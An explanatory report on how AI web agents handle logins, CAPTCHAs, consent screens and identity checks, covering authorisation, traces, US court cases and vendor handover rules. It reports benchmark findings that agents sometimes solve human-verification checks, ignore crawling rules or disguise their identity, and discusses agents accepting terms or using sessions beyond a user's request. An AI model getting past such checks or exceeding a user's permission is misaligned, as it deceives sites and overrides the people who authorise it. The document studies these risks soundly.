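# Logins, CAPTCHAs and human-verification steps in autonomous web agents: who authorises them and how they are recorded

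## Why web agents run into logins and human checks

A web agent is an AI model that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates in a browser to carry out a task for a user. Many tasks lead to pages that control access to a site: login forms, one-time codes, CAPTCHAs (short puzzles for telling people from programs), consent screens, and sometimes age or identity checks. To get past such a page, an agent needs both the skill to do so and authorisation, meaning permission from someone entitled to give it, whether that is the user, the site or the operator (the company or team that runs the agent). Developers encounter the same pages when they collect example runs to train agents.

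A web agent can run into logins and human checks even on a simple task. Suppose a user asks an agent to renew a library book. The library's site requires a card number and password, then texts a six-digit code to the user's phone. After that, a CAPTCHA blocks the "renew" button.

### The loop, the session and the trace

Web agents work in a loop. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026) describes one such agent for WebArena, a set of self-hosted practice websites. The browser software converts the page into an accessibility tree, a text outline of its links, buttons and fields. A language model reads that outline together with the page's address, the user's instruction and the agent's previous action. It reasons about where the task stands and outputs one action, such as clicking an element or typing into a field. The software performs the action, the page changes, and the cycle repeats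 until the model issues a stop action or runs out of steps.

Other agents work from screenshots of the page. The model in *WebFovea* (2026) receives the five most recent screenshots and the full text of its earlier thoughts and actions, and outputs a thought and a single action aimed at a point on the screen. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out each action through one function, which is the agent's only way to affect the browser. The operator controls the harness, so if the model outputs an action that types a password, the harness can hold back the keystrokes until the user agrees.

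After a successful login to the library, the server gives the browser a secret, normally stored in a cookie. The browser sends it back with every later request so that the server can match the request to a patron. This period of activity is called a session. NIST's *Glossary*, part of the US standards agency's guidelines on digital identity, describes a session as starting with an authentication event, ending with a termination, and being held together by a secret that the subscriber's software presents. The session therefore works the same way whoever is controlling the browser. If the user logs in and lets the agent continue, the agent acts as a signed-in patron. It can renew the book and do anything else the account allows, such as changing the postal address, unless the harness or the site stops it.

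The step-by-step record of a run is called a trace, or trajectory. In the benchmark of *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026), each step of a trace contains the page's address, a screenshot, the model's action in structured form and, where available, excerpts of the visible text. Fuller traces also include the model's reasoning and anything people said to the agent during the run. Without these additions, a trace of the loan renewal would show a completed login form and then the patron's account page. A reader could not tell from those two steps whether the user had approved the login, because the clicks are the same either way, so someone has to record the permission separately.

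### Four questions behind the barriers

In *AgentHeal*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) sorted the obstacles agents meet on the web into nine families, from dead links to paywalls. Two of these depend on the user: authentication (login walls, second factors and expired sessions) and human verification (CAPTCHAs and similar puzzles). Consent screens and identity checks add two more categories.

| Question | Usual form | At the library | What a pass establishes |
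|---|---|---|---|
| Which account is this? | Password, one-time code, passkey | Card number and password, then the texted code | The visitor controls the account's credentials |
| Is a person present? | CAPTCHA, unseen risk score | The puzzle before the "renew" button | The visitor resembled a person closely enough |
| Does the account holder agree? | Consent screen, terms of service | New borrowing rules to accept | Someone clicked "accept" in the account holder's session |
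| Who is this person in law? | Identity document, age check | Proof of identity on joining | The visitor matches a real person, or is above a set age |

The first row is authentication. In NIST's definition, a claimant shows that they are an account's subscriber by proving possession and control of one or more authenticators bound to the account. An authenticator can be a password or a passkey, which is a cryptographic key that the user typically unlocks with a fingerprint or a PIN. Under this definition a human does the proving, since a "subject" in these guidelines is a natural person. An agent that types the user's password therefore passes the login check without fitting the definition, because it controls the credentials but is not the subscriber.

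A consent screen requires no secret, such as a password, so any program that can click can accept a library's new borrowing rules. But the click is meant to record the patron's agreement, and if the agent accepts without asking, the library holds a record of an agreement the patron may never have made. An identity check, by contrast, requires something the agent doesn't have. The site requires evidence such as a driver's licence, and confirmation that the person presenting it is its owner.

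Verifying the identity of an account holder does not establish whether a person is using the account. Ari Juels, a computer scientist at Cornell, worked on a system that builds online identities from existing documents such as driver's licences. In Communications of the ACM's *Verification Systems Face an Identity Crisis*, Juels said that such a system makes users more accountable but cannot ensure that a person, rather than an AI, is using an account.

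Liu and colleagues treated the first two rows differently. Their rules let an agent log in with credentials that the user supplies, but forbid it to solve a human-verification challenge on the user's behalf. This distinction makes sense because users can share their own passwords, at least as far as the library's terms allow, but cannot waive a CAPTCHA, which is the library's own test of whether a person is there.

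Across the thirteen models in *AgentHeal*, average task success fell from 89.4% on open pages to 43.7% with a barrier in the way. The second figure does not isolate the effect of logins and CAPTCHAs, because it covers all nine families of barrier, including dead links and server outages, and the test environment's search engine ranked misleading look-alike pages highly. On 180 barriers recorded from real websites, average success was 63.4%.

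### Visible puzzles and unseen scores

According to Communications of the ACM, the search engine AltaVista introduced the first web check of this kind in 1997, requiring visitors to read blurred, squiggly letters and type them in. A laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University coined the name CAPTCHA a few years later. Later checks used pictures of buses and traffic signals, and then a box marked "I'm not a robot". Visitors don't see much of the checking behind the box. While they tick it, the site's software may also be analysing their mouse movements and typing patterns.

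Many checks now have no visible part. Google Cloud's *reCAPTCHA keys overview* lists four types of key for its widely used service. The first shows a checkbox and may follow it with a puzzle. The second has no checkbox but may show a puzzle after a risk analysis. The third shows a puzzle when the visitor's score crosses a threshold, and the fourth only returns a score and never shows a puzzle. Cloudflare's rival product, Turnstile, runs a series of small tests in the visitor's browser, including computational problems and checks for unusual browser behaviour. Site owners can hide it from visitors entirely.

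Google's score runs from 0.0, for an interaction that is probably fraudulent, to 1.0, for one that is very likely legitimate. Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for websites* explains that a score can come with reason codes, including ones for behaviour that matches an automated agent and for unusually heavy traffic. The site's owner decides how to respond to a score, and for login pages Google recommends asking low scorers for a second factor or an email confirmation. The texted code in the library example could have been triggered this way, with doubt about whether a person was present leading to a demand for more proof about the account.

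A visible puzzle appears in the agent's screenshot, but the agent sees only the consequences of a hidden check, and these can be misleading. In Google Cloud's *Best practices for protection from automated threats*, a sample policy against stolen passwords lets visitors who score above 0.5 proceed, sends those between 0.1 and 0.5 a code by email or text message, and shows those at 0.0 a message that their password is incorrect. Under that policy, an agent could enter the user's correct password and read that it was wrong. The trace would show the failed login but not the score that caused it, so a reviewer might blame the user's password or the agent's typing.

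### What the checks exist to stop

Sites use logins and human checks to protect against several kinds of abuse. The main threat to login pages is credential stuffing, in which attackers test stolen username and password pairs in bulk to see which still work. In credential cracking, they guess passwords instead. NIST requires sites to limit failed login attempts, which slows guessing. Sign-up pages face mass account creation, where one attacker opens many accounts for later misuse. Payment pages face carding, the testing of stolen card numbers through repeated small authorisations, and ticket sellers face scalping.

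*Category:Automated Threat*, a wiki page from the software-security foundation OWASP, lists 21 automated threats, including "CAPTCHA Defeat". It therefore counts passing a human check automatically as a threat in itself, alongside the frauds this makes possible.

Some sites add checks to keep automated traffic from overloading their servers. Duke University Libraries' main catalogue normally receives about one request per second from people using it. When bots collecting AI training data pushed the rate above 40 per second, the catalogue stopped working. Blocking individual addresses failed because the bots used thousands of them and were disguised as ordinary browsers. In June 2025 the libraries began rolling out a check that makes the visitor's browser do a small computation before the page loads. Staff noticed that the sites then responded much faster.

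### Why a legitimate agent looks like an attacker

The agent renewing a loan opens a login page, fills in credentials at machine speed and goes straight to the function it wants. Abusive programs do the same on a larger scale. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic*, which reports on research by the security company Thales, puts the difficulty of telling legitimate from malicious automation down to their shared channels, workflows and infrastructure. Thales' *Bad Bot Report* (2026) attributes 53% of internet traffic to bots and 40% to bad bots. Thales sells protection against bots, so the exact shares deserve some caution, but a site that sees anything like this mix has reason to treat unknown software as hostile.

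It may be easier for a site to detect that a visitor is software than to determine the purpose of its visit. In early 2026, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues sent six web agents to their own test sites for *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026). By combining traits of the network connection, the request and the browser, they could distinguish all six from human visitors. Some of the cloud-based agents also connected from data-centre addresses, which already had a poor reputation. None of these traits reveals why an agent is visiting, since an agent helping a patron and a program testing passwords can run on the same browser software in the same data centre. AWS's *Reducing CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth* acknowledges that sites block legitimate agents because they cannot reliably tell them from malicious bots. It offers a partial remedy, signed requests that identify the agent's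 operator to the site.

Bot checks on some library catalogues have blocked Library Extension, a browser add-on that shows patrons whether their local library holds a book. The add-on is much simpler than an AI agent. It reads catalogue pages in the patron's own browser and solves no puzzles, but the checks intercept its request before the catalogue returns any content. Library Extension's *Troubleshooting library catalogs that use bot challenges*, updated in August 2026, records different outcomes for patrons who wanted the same thing. The block on catalogues hosted by SirsiDynix, a large provider, had gone, but Houston Public Library had declined to support the tool.

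Sites also block people by mistake. Duke University Libraries warn that the risk is higher for visitors who use older browsers or have cookies or scripts switched off. Mauro Migliardi of Padua University described the problem for privacy-minded users to Communications of the ACM: "you clear everything—and then you look like a machine". These checks are therefore only weak evidence of whether a blocked visitor was doing anything wrong or whether an admitted one was welcome.

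### Ability is not permission

Web agents in 2026 pass many of these checks, but unevenly. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) measured average success rates from 9% to 90% across eight models on simulated CAPTCHA pages. *HLL* counts a solved CAPTCHA as a success, whereas *AgentHeal* counts it as a violation and gives no credit for tasks completed that way. The two benchmarks are compatible because Song and colleagues built their own test pages, so they could measure skill without breaking any outside site's rules. A high score on *HLL* doesn't show whether an agent would commit violations on *AgentHeal*.

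Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a model's skill and restraint vary separately. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, found a legitimate way round the barrier in 11.1% of the solvable sandbox cases and took at least one forbidden action in 7.3% of sandbox runs. The larger and newer Qwen3.8-27B found a legitimate way round in 45.8% of solvable cases and took a forbidden action in 13.6% of runs. GPT-6.1-Sol found one in 48.7% of solvable cases but took a forbidden action in only 7.1% of runs. Forbidden actions included ignoring a site's crawling rules and disguising the agent's identity as well as solving human checks, so the forbidden-action rates measure general conduct.

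Authentication invites the same confusion, partly because "authorize" has two meanings. NIST defines it as a decision to grant access, which a system typically makes automatically from what it knows about the subject. The library's server makes that decision each time it accepts the session cookie. The authorisation that matters for an agent is a decision by people. The patron decides whether the agent may use the login for this purpose, and the library decides whether software may enter pages it has put behind a human check. The agent can enter the right password and code, solve the puzzle and renew the book even if neither the patron nor the library has agreed to it.

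## Who has the right to let an agent through

An agent can properly renew the book only if the patron, the library and the operator all agree. The operator must agree because it decides what its product will do. None of the three can give permission on another's behalf. For a work account, the employer also has a say.

### What each party can grant

Users can let an agent into their own accounts and limit what it does there. A library patron who asks an agent to renew a loan has agreed to a login and a renewal, but the request cannot reasonably be read as permission to change the postal address, even though the session allows it. Users can also agree to terms in their own names. But the library sets the conditions for using its catalogue, and if those exclude automated software, the patron cannot waive them.

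The site controls access to its service. It can admit all agents, only those from operators it knows, or none, and it can set different rules for searching the catalogue and placing orders. Its permission doesn't cover any particular account. When a library admits agents, it doesn't give them a patron's consent to log in as that patron. It can also be hard to tell who decided to use a check. Companies such as SirsiDynix host catalogues for libraries, so the host may have switched on a check that the library's own staff never considered.

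The operator cannot authorise entry to anyone else's account or website, but it can forbid its agent to take certain steps. It may decide that the agent never types a password, or that the user must take over at every CAPTCHA. It also chooses which sites the product serves and whether the agent identifies itself to them. Amazon and Meta disagreed over such choices in September 2026, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and began blocking the assistant after Meta declined. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that passwords go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them.

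An employee usually has a login in order to do a job, and the account belongs to the employer. Knowing the password doesn't entitle the employee to give it to an agent of their own choosing. The pages behind the login may hold customers' or colleagues' data, and many agents send screenshots to their operator's servers, so the employer has reason to vet the operator as well as the task. But the employer cannot waive another company's CAPTCHA, and if its contract with a software supplier restricts logins to named staff, it needs the supplier's agreement before an agent uses one.

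### Which barriers need whose permission

| Barrier | User | Site | Operator | Employer (work accounts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Needed, for the user's own account | Needed if its terms restrict sharing or automation | Decides whether the agent may handle passwords | Needed, because it holds the account |
| One-time code | Needed for each login | Same as for the password | Decides whether the agent may handle codes | Needed |
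| CAPTCHA | Needed for the task, but cannot waive the check | Needed, and only the site can waive the check | Decides whether the agent may attempt it | Cannot waive the check |
| Consent screen | Needed, because the decision is the user's | Needed if it requires the user to click in person | Decides whether the agent must ask first | Needed if the consent covers company data |
| Terms at sign-up | Needed, because the terms will bind the user | Needed, because it decides how people may open accounts | Decides whether the agent may open accounts | Needed if the terms will bind the company |
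| Identity check | Needed, because the evidence is the user's | Needed, though a law may prevent the site from waiving the check | Decides whether the agent may handle documents | Cannot stand in for the person |

Giving an agent a one-time code means something different from giving it a password. A password lasts for months, and the patron may have forgotten sharing it. A code arrives during a login attempt, so a patron who reads it out is approving that login. This is true only if the patron has to pass the code on. An agent with access to the patron's messages can complete the login without the patron knowing, and permission to read messages is a poor substitute for permission to log in.

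The main difficulty with a consent screen is knowing whether the user agrees to the terms. An agent can't tell from a request to renew a book whether the patron would accept new borrowing rules, so it has to ask. If the patron has read the rules and told the agent to accept them, the library seems to lose nothing when the agent clicks, because its record of the patron's agreement is accurate.

Someone without an account may not yet have agreed to a site's terms, including any ban on agents. Signing up can bind them to that ban, so an agent that accepts the terms without reading them may immediately put its user in breach. When Amazon blocked Muse, it told shoppers in a pop-up that "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use", and that customers had already agreed to those conditions.

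A user can authorise an agent to upload a driver's licence for an identity check, but the agent cannot take the place of the person in the photograph. Where a law requires the site to check age or identity, the site cannot exempt an agent's user, however permissive its automation policy is.

The CAPTCHA row leaves one case unclear, in which the patron takes over the browser, solves the puzzle and hands control back to the agent, which then presses the "renew" button. A person solved the puzzle, so the answer was honest. But if the library put the puzzle there to keep software away from the button, the agent is still doing what the library wanted to prevent. Only the library can say what the puzzle was for, and few sites explain this on the page.

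### User choice against site control

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity shows both sides of the main dispute. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional built-in agent called the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon through a customer's account.

The case for user choice starts from the fact that a website sends a page, but the user's own software controls how it is presented, whether in larger type, read aloud, or with the address already filled in. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address and payment details at checkout, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). If a patron who cannot use a mouse may control the library's site with voice software, it also seems arbitrary to forbid an agent that makes the same clicks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights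 group, supported Perplexity in court alongside Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and three other organisations, in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026).

Amazon answered that an agent does more than a browser, which only displays pages, and noted that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. In the dispute over Muse, Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson made a comparison to food-delivery apps and the restaurants they order from. She argued that services that buy on a customer's behalf should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. The broader argument for site control is that the site pays for the servers, deals with fraud and sets the terms of access, and that a customer who accepts those terms cannot change them for a third party.

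The user-choice side has the better case on passwords. A password exists so that the account holder can control the account, and here the account holder has chosen to act through software. The site still has a stake, because storing a password in more places makes it easier to steal, and the site may have to deal with the hijacked account. But this is more a reason to regulate how agents log in, for instance by forbidding operators to store passwords, than a reason to ban agents. Amazon's complaint about how Muse handles credentials supports regulation of this kind. Constantin also reports Amazon's complaint that agents bypass the personalisation on its shopping pages, but that objection would apply however safely the agent logged in.

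The CAPTCHA is different because it tests whether a person is present, and a person using a screen reader still is. A patron's freedom to choose tools doesn't include a right to mislead the library about this. Defenders of user choice can reply that the library cares about preventing abuse and overload, not about presence as such, and that an agent that renews one book causes neither. This may well be true of the individual agent, but the library often cannot distinguish it from a harmful program. Since the library and its other patrons are harmed if the guess is wrong, it seems reasonable for the library to decide. The reply has more force where a check shuts out people, such as patrons with disabilities or old browsers. They have a good claim to another way in, such as a telephone line or an exemption, but it is up to the library to provide one, and their claim doesn't entitle the agent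 to pass as a person.

Law professor Eric Goldman accepts that sites need the power to exclude in order to fend off hostile attacks, but expects them to claim more of it than they should. He was commenting on the Perplexity case on his blog, beneath McCarthy's (2026) analysis, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. If every site's stated wishes carried legal force, people might have to check whether they are allowed to visit each service they use, or risk serious liability by accident. A site can therefore be entitled to set a condition even if not every breach of it deserves the penalties for hacking.

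### When a site objects and the user agrees

The leading court cases interpret US statutes, so they do not settle the question in Britain or the EU. The main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal anti-hacking law that carries criminal penalties and allows civil suits. To win a civil claim, a site must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information from a protected computer, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

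In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the defendant ran a service that brought people's social-media accounts together, and its users had voluntarily shared their Facebook credentials with it. The company carried on after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have shared their credentials, and that continuing after such a letter breaches the CFAA. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), no court had applied this framework to AI agents until Amazon sued Perplexity.

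Amazon's case against Perplexity looked similar. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity also declined to send an identifying label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and its Californian counterpart. On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept the Assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. She found Perplexity's access unauthorised because Amazon had not agreed to it, even if the account holders had. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

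At the appeals hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested as a comparison that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, Stockopedia reported. Judge John Hinderaker said the 1986 law was "not really built" to consider AI.

The panel decided the case on 4 August 2026 by asking who had accessed Amazon's computers, without choosing between the analogies. By the judges' account, the customer gives the Assistant a task, and the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the page. The browser on the customer's computer then exchanges data with Amazon. On the record before the panel, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The CFAA applies to "whoever" gains access, meaning a person or a company, and the panel classed the Assistant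 as a tool. It concluded that the customer had accessed Amazon's computers with the tool's help and that Perplexity had not. The Californian claim failed for the same reason, and the panel cancelled the injunction.

The judges also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary customers to prosecution for using an AI browser. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that, when weighing the practical effects, they found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and abstract, including the risk that the Assistant would miss the best price. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes them as writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a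 nascent technology".

The panel held that Perplexity had not itself entered Amazon's site, so Perplexity's authorisation did not matter. It therefore did not decide whether a customer's permission outweighs Amazon's refusal. *Power Ventures* still stands for operators that enter a site themselves. The panel distinguished that case because Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to appear on Facebook, and because the earlier court had assumed access and focused on authorisation.

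Much then depends on where an agent's browser runs. Comet runs on the customer's machine. Some other agents run in the operator's data centre, so the operator's computers contact the site directly. Cooley's lawyers expect such designs to carry more risk, and the panel left open whether access by these agents, or by agents with more autonomy, would count as the operator's own. The customer may notice no difference between the two designs and may have given the same permission in both cases.

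The decision also seems to offer little protection to developers who run agents to collect training demonstrations. If the person directing the tool is the one who accesses the site, these developers cannot point to an independent customer's choice, because that person is their own employee or contractor. No court in these cases has considered that situation.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case has returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that was inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. This could matter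 a great deal if it concerns how the servers connect to Amazon, because the panel's conclusion depends on that fact. The August ruling was only a pre-trial judgement about who was likely to win.

### What contracts still allow

According to Constantin, Amazon's September moves against both companies relied on contract law instead of hacking law. The August decision left that option open. The panel said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service, and it declined to decide whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, including for torts (civil wrongs such as interfering with someone's property).

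In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that collecting publicly available data from LinkedIn was not access without authorisation under the CFAA, the US hacking statute. But the district court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction requiring it to stop, according to lawyers at Ropes & Gray. When Reddit sued the AI company Anthropic in June 2025, its claims included breach of contract and trespass to chattels (here, interference with its servers), according to a footnote in Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) in a later case.

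Under contract law, responsibility probably falls on the user, who accepted the terms. Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring claims against Perplexity's customers, possibly even under the CFAA, if Perplexity itself is not liable. The panel wanted to spare users that exposure, but by identifying the user as the one who accesses the site, it may have made the user the natural defendant. A large retailer has little to gain from suing its own shoppers, and closing an account costs much less. For the patron, the practical risk of using a forbidden agent is probably losing the library card.

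In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are permitted to see information do not exceed their authorised access under the CFAA by looking it up for an improper purpose. An employer whose employee uses an agent in a system the employee may use would therefore probably have to rely on company policy and the employment contract rather than the CFAA.

### Bot checks as locks on copyrighted work

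Sites also have a copyright argument against bypassing human-verification checks. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress passed it in 1998 with encrypted films and software in mind. In 2026, two federal judges ruled within weeks of each other on whether it also covers SearchGuard, the browser tests and CAPTCHAs Google uses to keep automated software out of its search results. Both cases involve SerpApi, which sells data from those results.

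In the New York case, Reddit alleges that SerpApi's service gets past SearchGuard and that Perplexity uses it to collect Reddit posts from Google's results. The companies argued that SearchGuard cannot control access to something that any human visitor may read. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains that the judge disagreed and compared SearchGuard to a face-recognition lock that lets a home's residents in and keeps other visitors out. This resembles the site-control argument about CAPTCHAs, that a site can open a page to people and close it to software, using the check to enforce the difference.

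The judge also found it plausible that Perplexity itself had circumvented SearchGuard, because it allegedly set the terms of the searches and ran them. Perplexity had argued that merely buying scraped data could not make it liable, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). Within about a week, one court treated Perplexity as a plausible direct actor and another treated its customer as the actor. The rulings are compatible because the statutes differ and, in Reddit's allegations, Perplexity did not reach the data through a customer's browser. Most of Reddit's DMCA claims can now proceed, but the judge has not found that anyone broke the law, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes the complaint's factual allegations are true.

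Google had less success in California with its own suit against SerpApi. On 20 July 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed all of its claims, as reported in PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026). She reasoned that where a results page contains no copyrighted content, SearchGuard guards nothing that the DMCA protects, and she dismissed those claims for good. Some results include copyrighted images that Google licenses, but she found that Google had not alleged facts showing that the images' owners had authorised SearchGuard. She also found that Google had adequately alleged circumvention, and she let it amend its claims about the images. Google did so, and in August SerpApi (2026) moved to dismiss the amended complaint, arguing that Google had still not shown any copyright owner's authority. The motion gave a hearing date of 29 September 2026.

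The New York judge distinguished the Californian decision on this point because Reddit had described specific terms in its agreement with Google that required protection against unauthorised access. Reddit did not need to have approved SearchGuard by name. Under both decisions, the DMCA protects a bot check only if it controls access to copyrighted work and does so with the copyright owner's authority. The CAPTCHA before the library's "renew" button would probably fail that test, because it guards a function of the patron's account, while one that controls access to a collection of e-books might pass. However, both lawsuits concern software that gathers search results in bulk, and neither judge had to consider an agent that meets a CAPTCHA while doing a task for one account holder.

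## How an agent stops and hands control to a person

An agent often reaches a login page or a CAPTCHA mid-task, when the person whose permission it needs may be doing something else. OpenAI and Anthropic address this with handovers, in which the agent stops and the user either performs the next step or approves it.

### A handover step by step

Suppose the library patron asks ChatGPT to handle the renewal using its cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer. OpenAI's help page *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes how the patron takes over to log in. The agent must first recognise that the library's page is a login page. It then pauses and asks the patron to sign in, but a second model checks the request for signs of phishing before it appears. The patron can see the site's address and a preview of the form, and can inspect the live page before typing anything.

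The patron enters the card number and password in a secure form, which sends them directly to the remote browser, and then enters the code sent by text message. According to OpenAI, the model cannot see the username or password and ChatGPT does not store them. The patron has to log in through the agent's browser session, because logging in on a phone would put the library's cookie on the phone and leave the agent logged out.

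The agent then has to work out what has changed, because its last screenshot is out of date. The new page might show the patron's account, an error message or the CAPTCHA. In its help page *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI warned that the product, since withdrawn, might fail to resume after a takeover and have to prompt the user again. One possible cause, based on OpenAI's guidance for developers, is that the browser and the conversation with the model keep separate state, so continuing the conversation does not restore a login. An agent could therefore resume with a record of a successful login but no logged-in session.

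ChatGPT also stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires or the user clears the site's data. Notebookcheck points out that this session is on a computer at OpenAI. A patron who signs in to renew one book may therefore have also given next month's task access to the account, with no login page to prompt a second decision.

### Four ways to involve the user

| Method | Who performs the step | What the user must notice | At the library |
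|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | The user | Whether the page is genuine | The patron types the password |
| Confirmation | The agent, once the user approves | Whether the proposed step is right | The patron approves the renewal and the agent clicks "renew" |
| Supervised viewing | The agent, while the user watches | A mistake as it happens | The patron stops the agent if it opens the address form |
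| Standing permission | The agent, without asking | What the permission covers and whether it still applies | The patron allows all actions on the library's site |

Takeover suits steps that the agent should not perform. It keeps passwords away from the model and lets a person complete tests meant for people. It also requires the most work from the user, who has to stop what they are doing and operate a browser.

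Confirmation is quicker, and it works well for a consent screen if the user sees the terms as well as the button. Supervised viewing requires continuous attention, which software can measure only crudely. It can detect that the user has left the page, but not that the user is looking at the page without paying attention. With standing permission, the user decides before knowing which steps the agent will take.

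### OpenAI's Operator

OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a browser through screenshots, in January 2025. The *Operator System Card* (2025) describes safeguards in which the agent asks the user to confirm an action, requires the user to watch it work, or refuses the task. Before adding these safeguards, OpenAI tested the model on 100 requests like those it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 harmful mistakes. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes, but the other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder set for the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%.

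In a separate test of 607 tasks across 20 categories of risky action, the finished model asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that needed it. This figure measures recall, which does not penalise needless requests, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. The figure is also not specific to logins, since the risky actions included purchases, sending emails and deleting calendar events.

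On some sites, including email services, OpenAI required users to watch the agent work. In this "watch mode", the agent paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page. The agent refused some tasks altogether, such as banking transactions.

When OpenAI introduced the underlying model, it said the model seeks the user's confirmation for actions such as entering login details and responding to CAPTCHA forms. That wording does not distinguish between approving a step and performing it. The difference matters most for CAPTCHAs, because the user cannot waive them.

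### Current rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has tried several ways of handling logins. ChatGPT agent, which absorbed Operator, asked the user to take over the browser whenever a task required a login. The cloud browser was stricter at first. According to the July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent accepted no credentials, and a task stopped if the site required a sign-in. This made it hard for the agent to misuse an account, but it also ruled out tasks that needed one, such as renewing a library loan. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI added a secure sign-in form on 25 August.

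| Product | At a login | At a CAPTCHA or other bot check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Operator, January 2025 | The agent seeks confirmation | The agent seeks confirmation |
| ChatGPT agent (withdrawn) | The user takes over | No specific rule on its help page |
| ChatGPT cloud browser, July 2026 | The task stops | The task may stop |
| ChatGPT cloud browser, current | The user fills in a secure form | The site may block the task, and the agent asks for a takeover if it gets stuck |
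| ChatGPT desktop browser | The agent waits while the user signs in | No specific rule on its help page |
| Claude Code with Chrome | The agent pauses for the user | The agent pauses for the user |
| Claude in Chrome | The agent needs explicit permission to enter sensitive information | Anthropic forbids "bypassing bot authorizations" |

OpenAI's current rules for the cloud browser no longer mention CAPTCHAs by name. OpenAI says that each website decides whether to admit the cloud browser. If a site is blocked, it suggests that users try another site or open the page in their own browser. It also explains to website owners how to let the agent in. At the library's CAPTCHA, the patron might therefore be asked to take over, or the task might be unable to continue.

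The cloud browser prompts the user for approval before visiting a new website unless the user changes the setting. Under "Auto approve", ChatGPT reviews the address and prompts the user only if it seems unsafe. Under "Always allow", which OpenAI advises against, the browser can visit any site without a prompt. Under both settings, the user must still separately confirm actions that are hard to reverse or commit the user to something, such as a booking or a payment. Keeping this confirmation separate is sensible because a patron who lets the agent read the library's website has not agreed to new borrowing rules.

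The simplest published rule is Anthropic's for its programming agent, Claude Code. According to *Use Claude Code with Chrome (beta)*, the agent pauses at a login page or CAPTCHA and asks the user to handle it. But it also shares the browser's login state, so it can enter any site where the user is already signed in. OpenAI offers a similar arrangement through a Chrome extension, and *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* tells users to check which account is active before letting ChatGPT continue. Neither product would ask a patron who is still signed in to the library from last week to log in. The agent's authority to use the account would then rest on the original request and whatever site permissions the patron had set.

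Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three permission modes for the company's browser extension. In "Manually approve", Claude asks for approval before each action in the newer version of the side panel. In an older version, it asks the user to approve a plan listing the websites and the approach. In "Automatically approve", the newer panel's default, Claude reviews each action for safety, blocks those it judges unsafe and asks the user when necessary. In "Skip all approvals", Claude acts without asking, and nothing checks its actions automatically.

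Users can also give standing permission for a site. Claude must still ask before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information or granting authorisations, which seems to include giving an app access to an account. Some steps are prohibited even if the user approves them, including creating accounts and handling sensitive identity data, so at the library Claude cannot accept the terms for a new card or submit a driver's licence.

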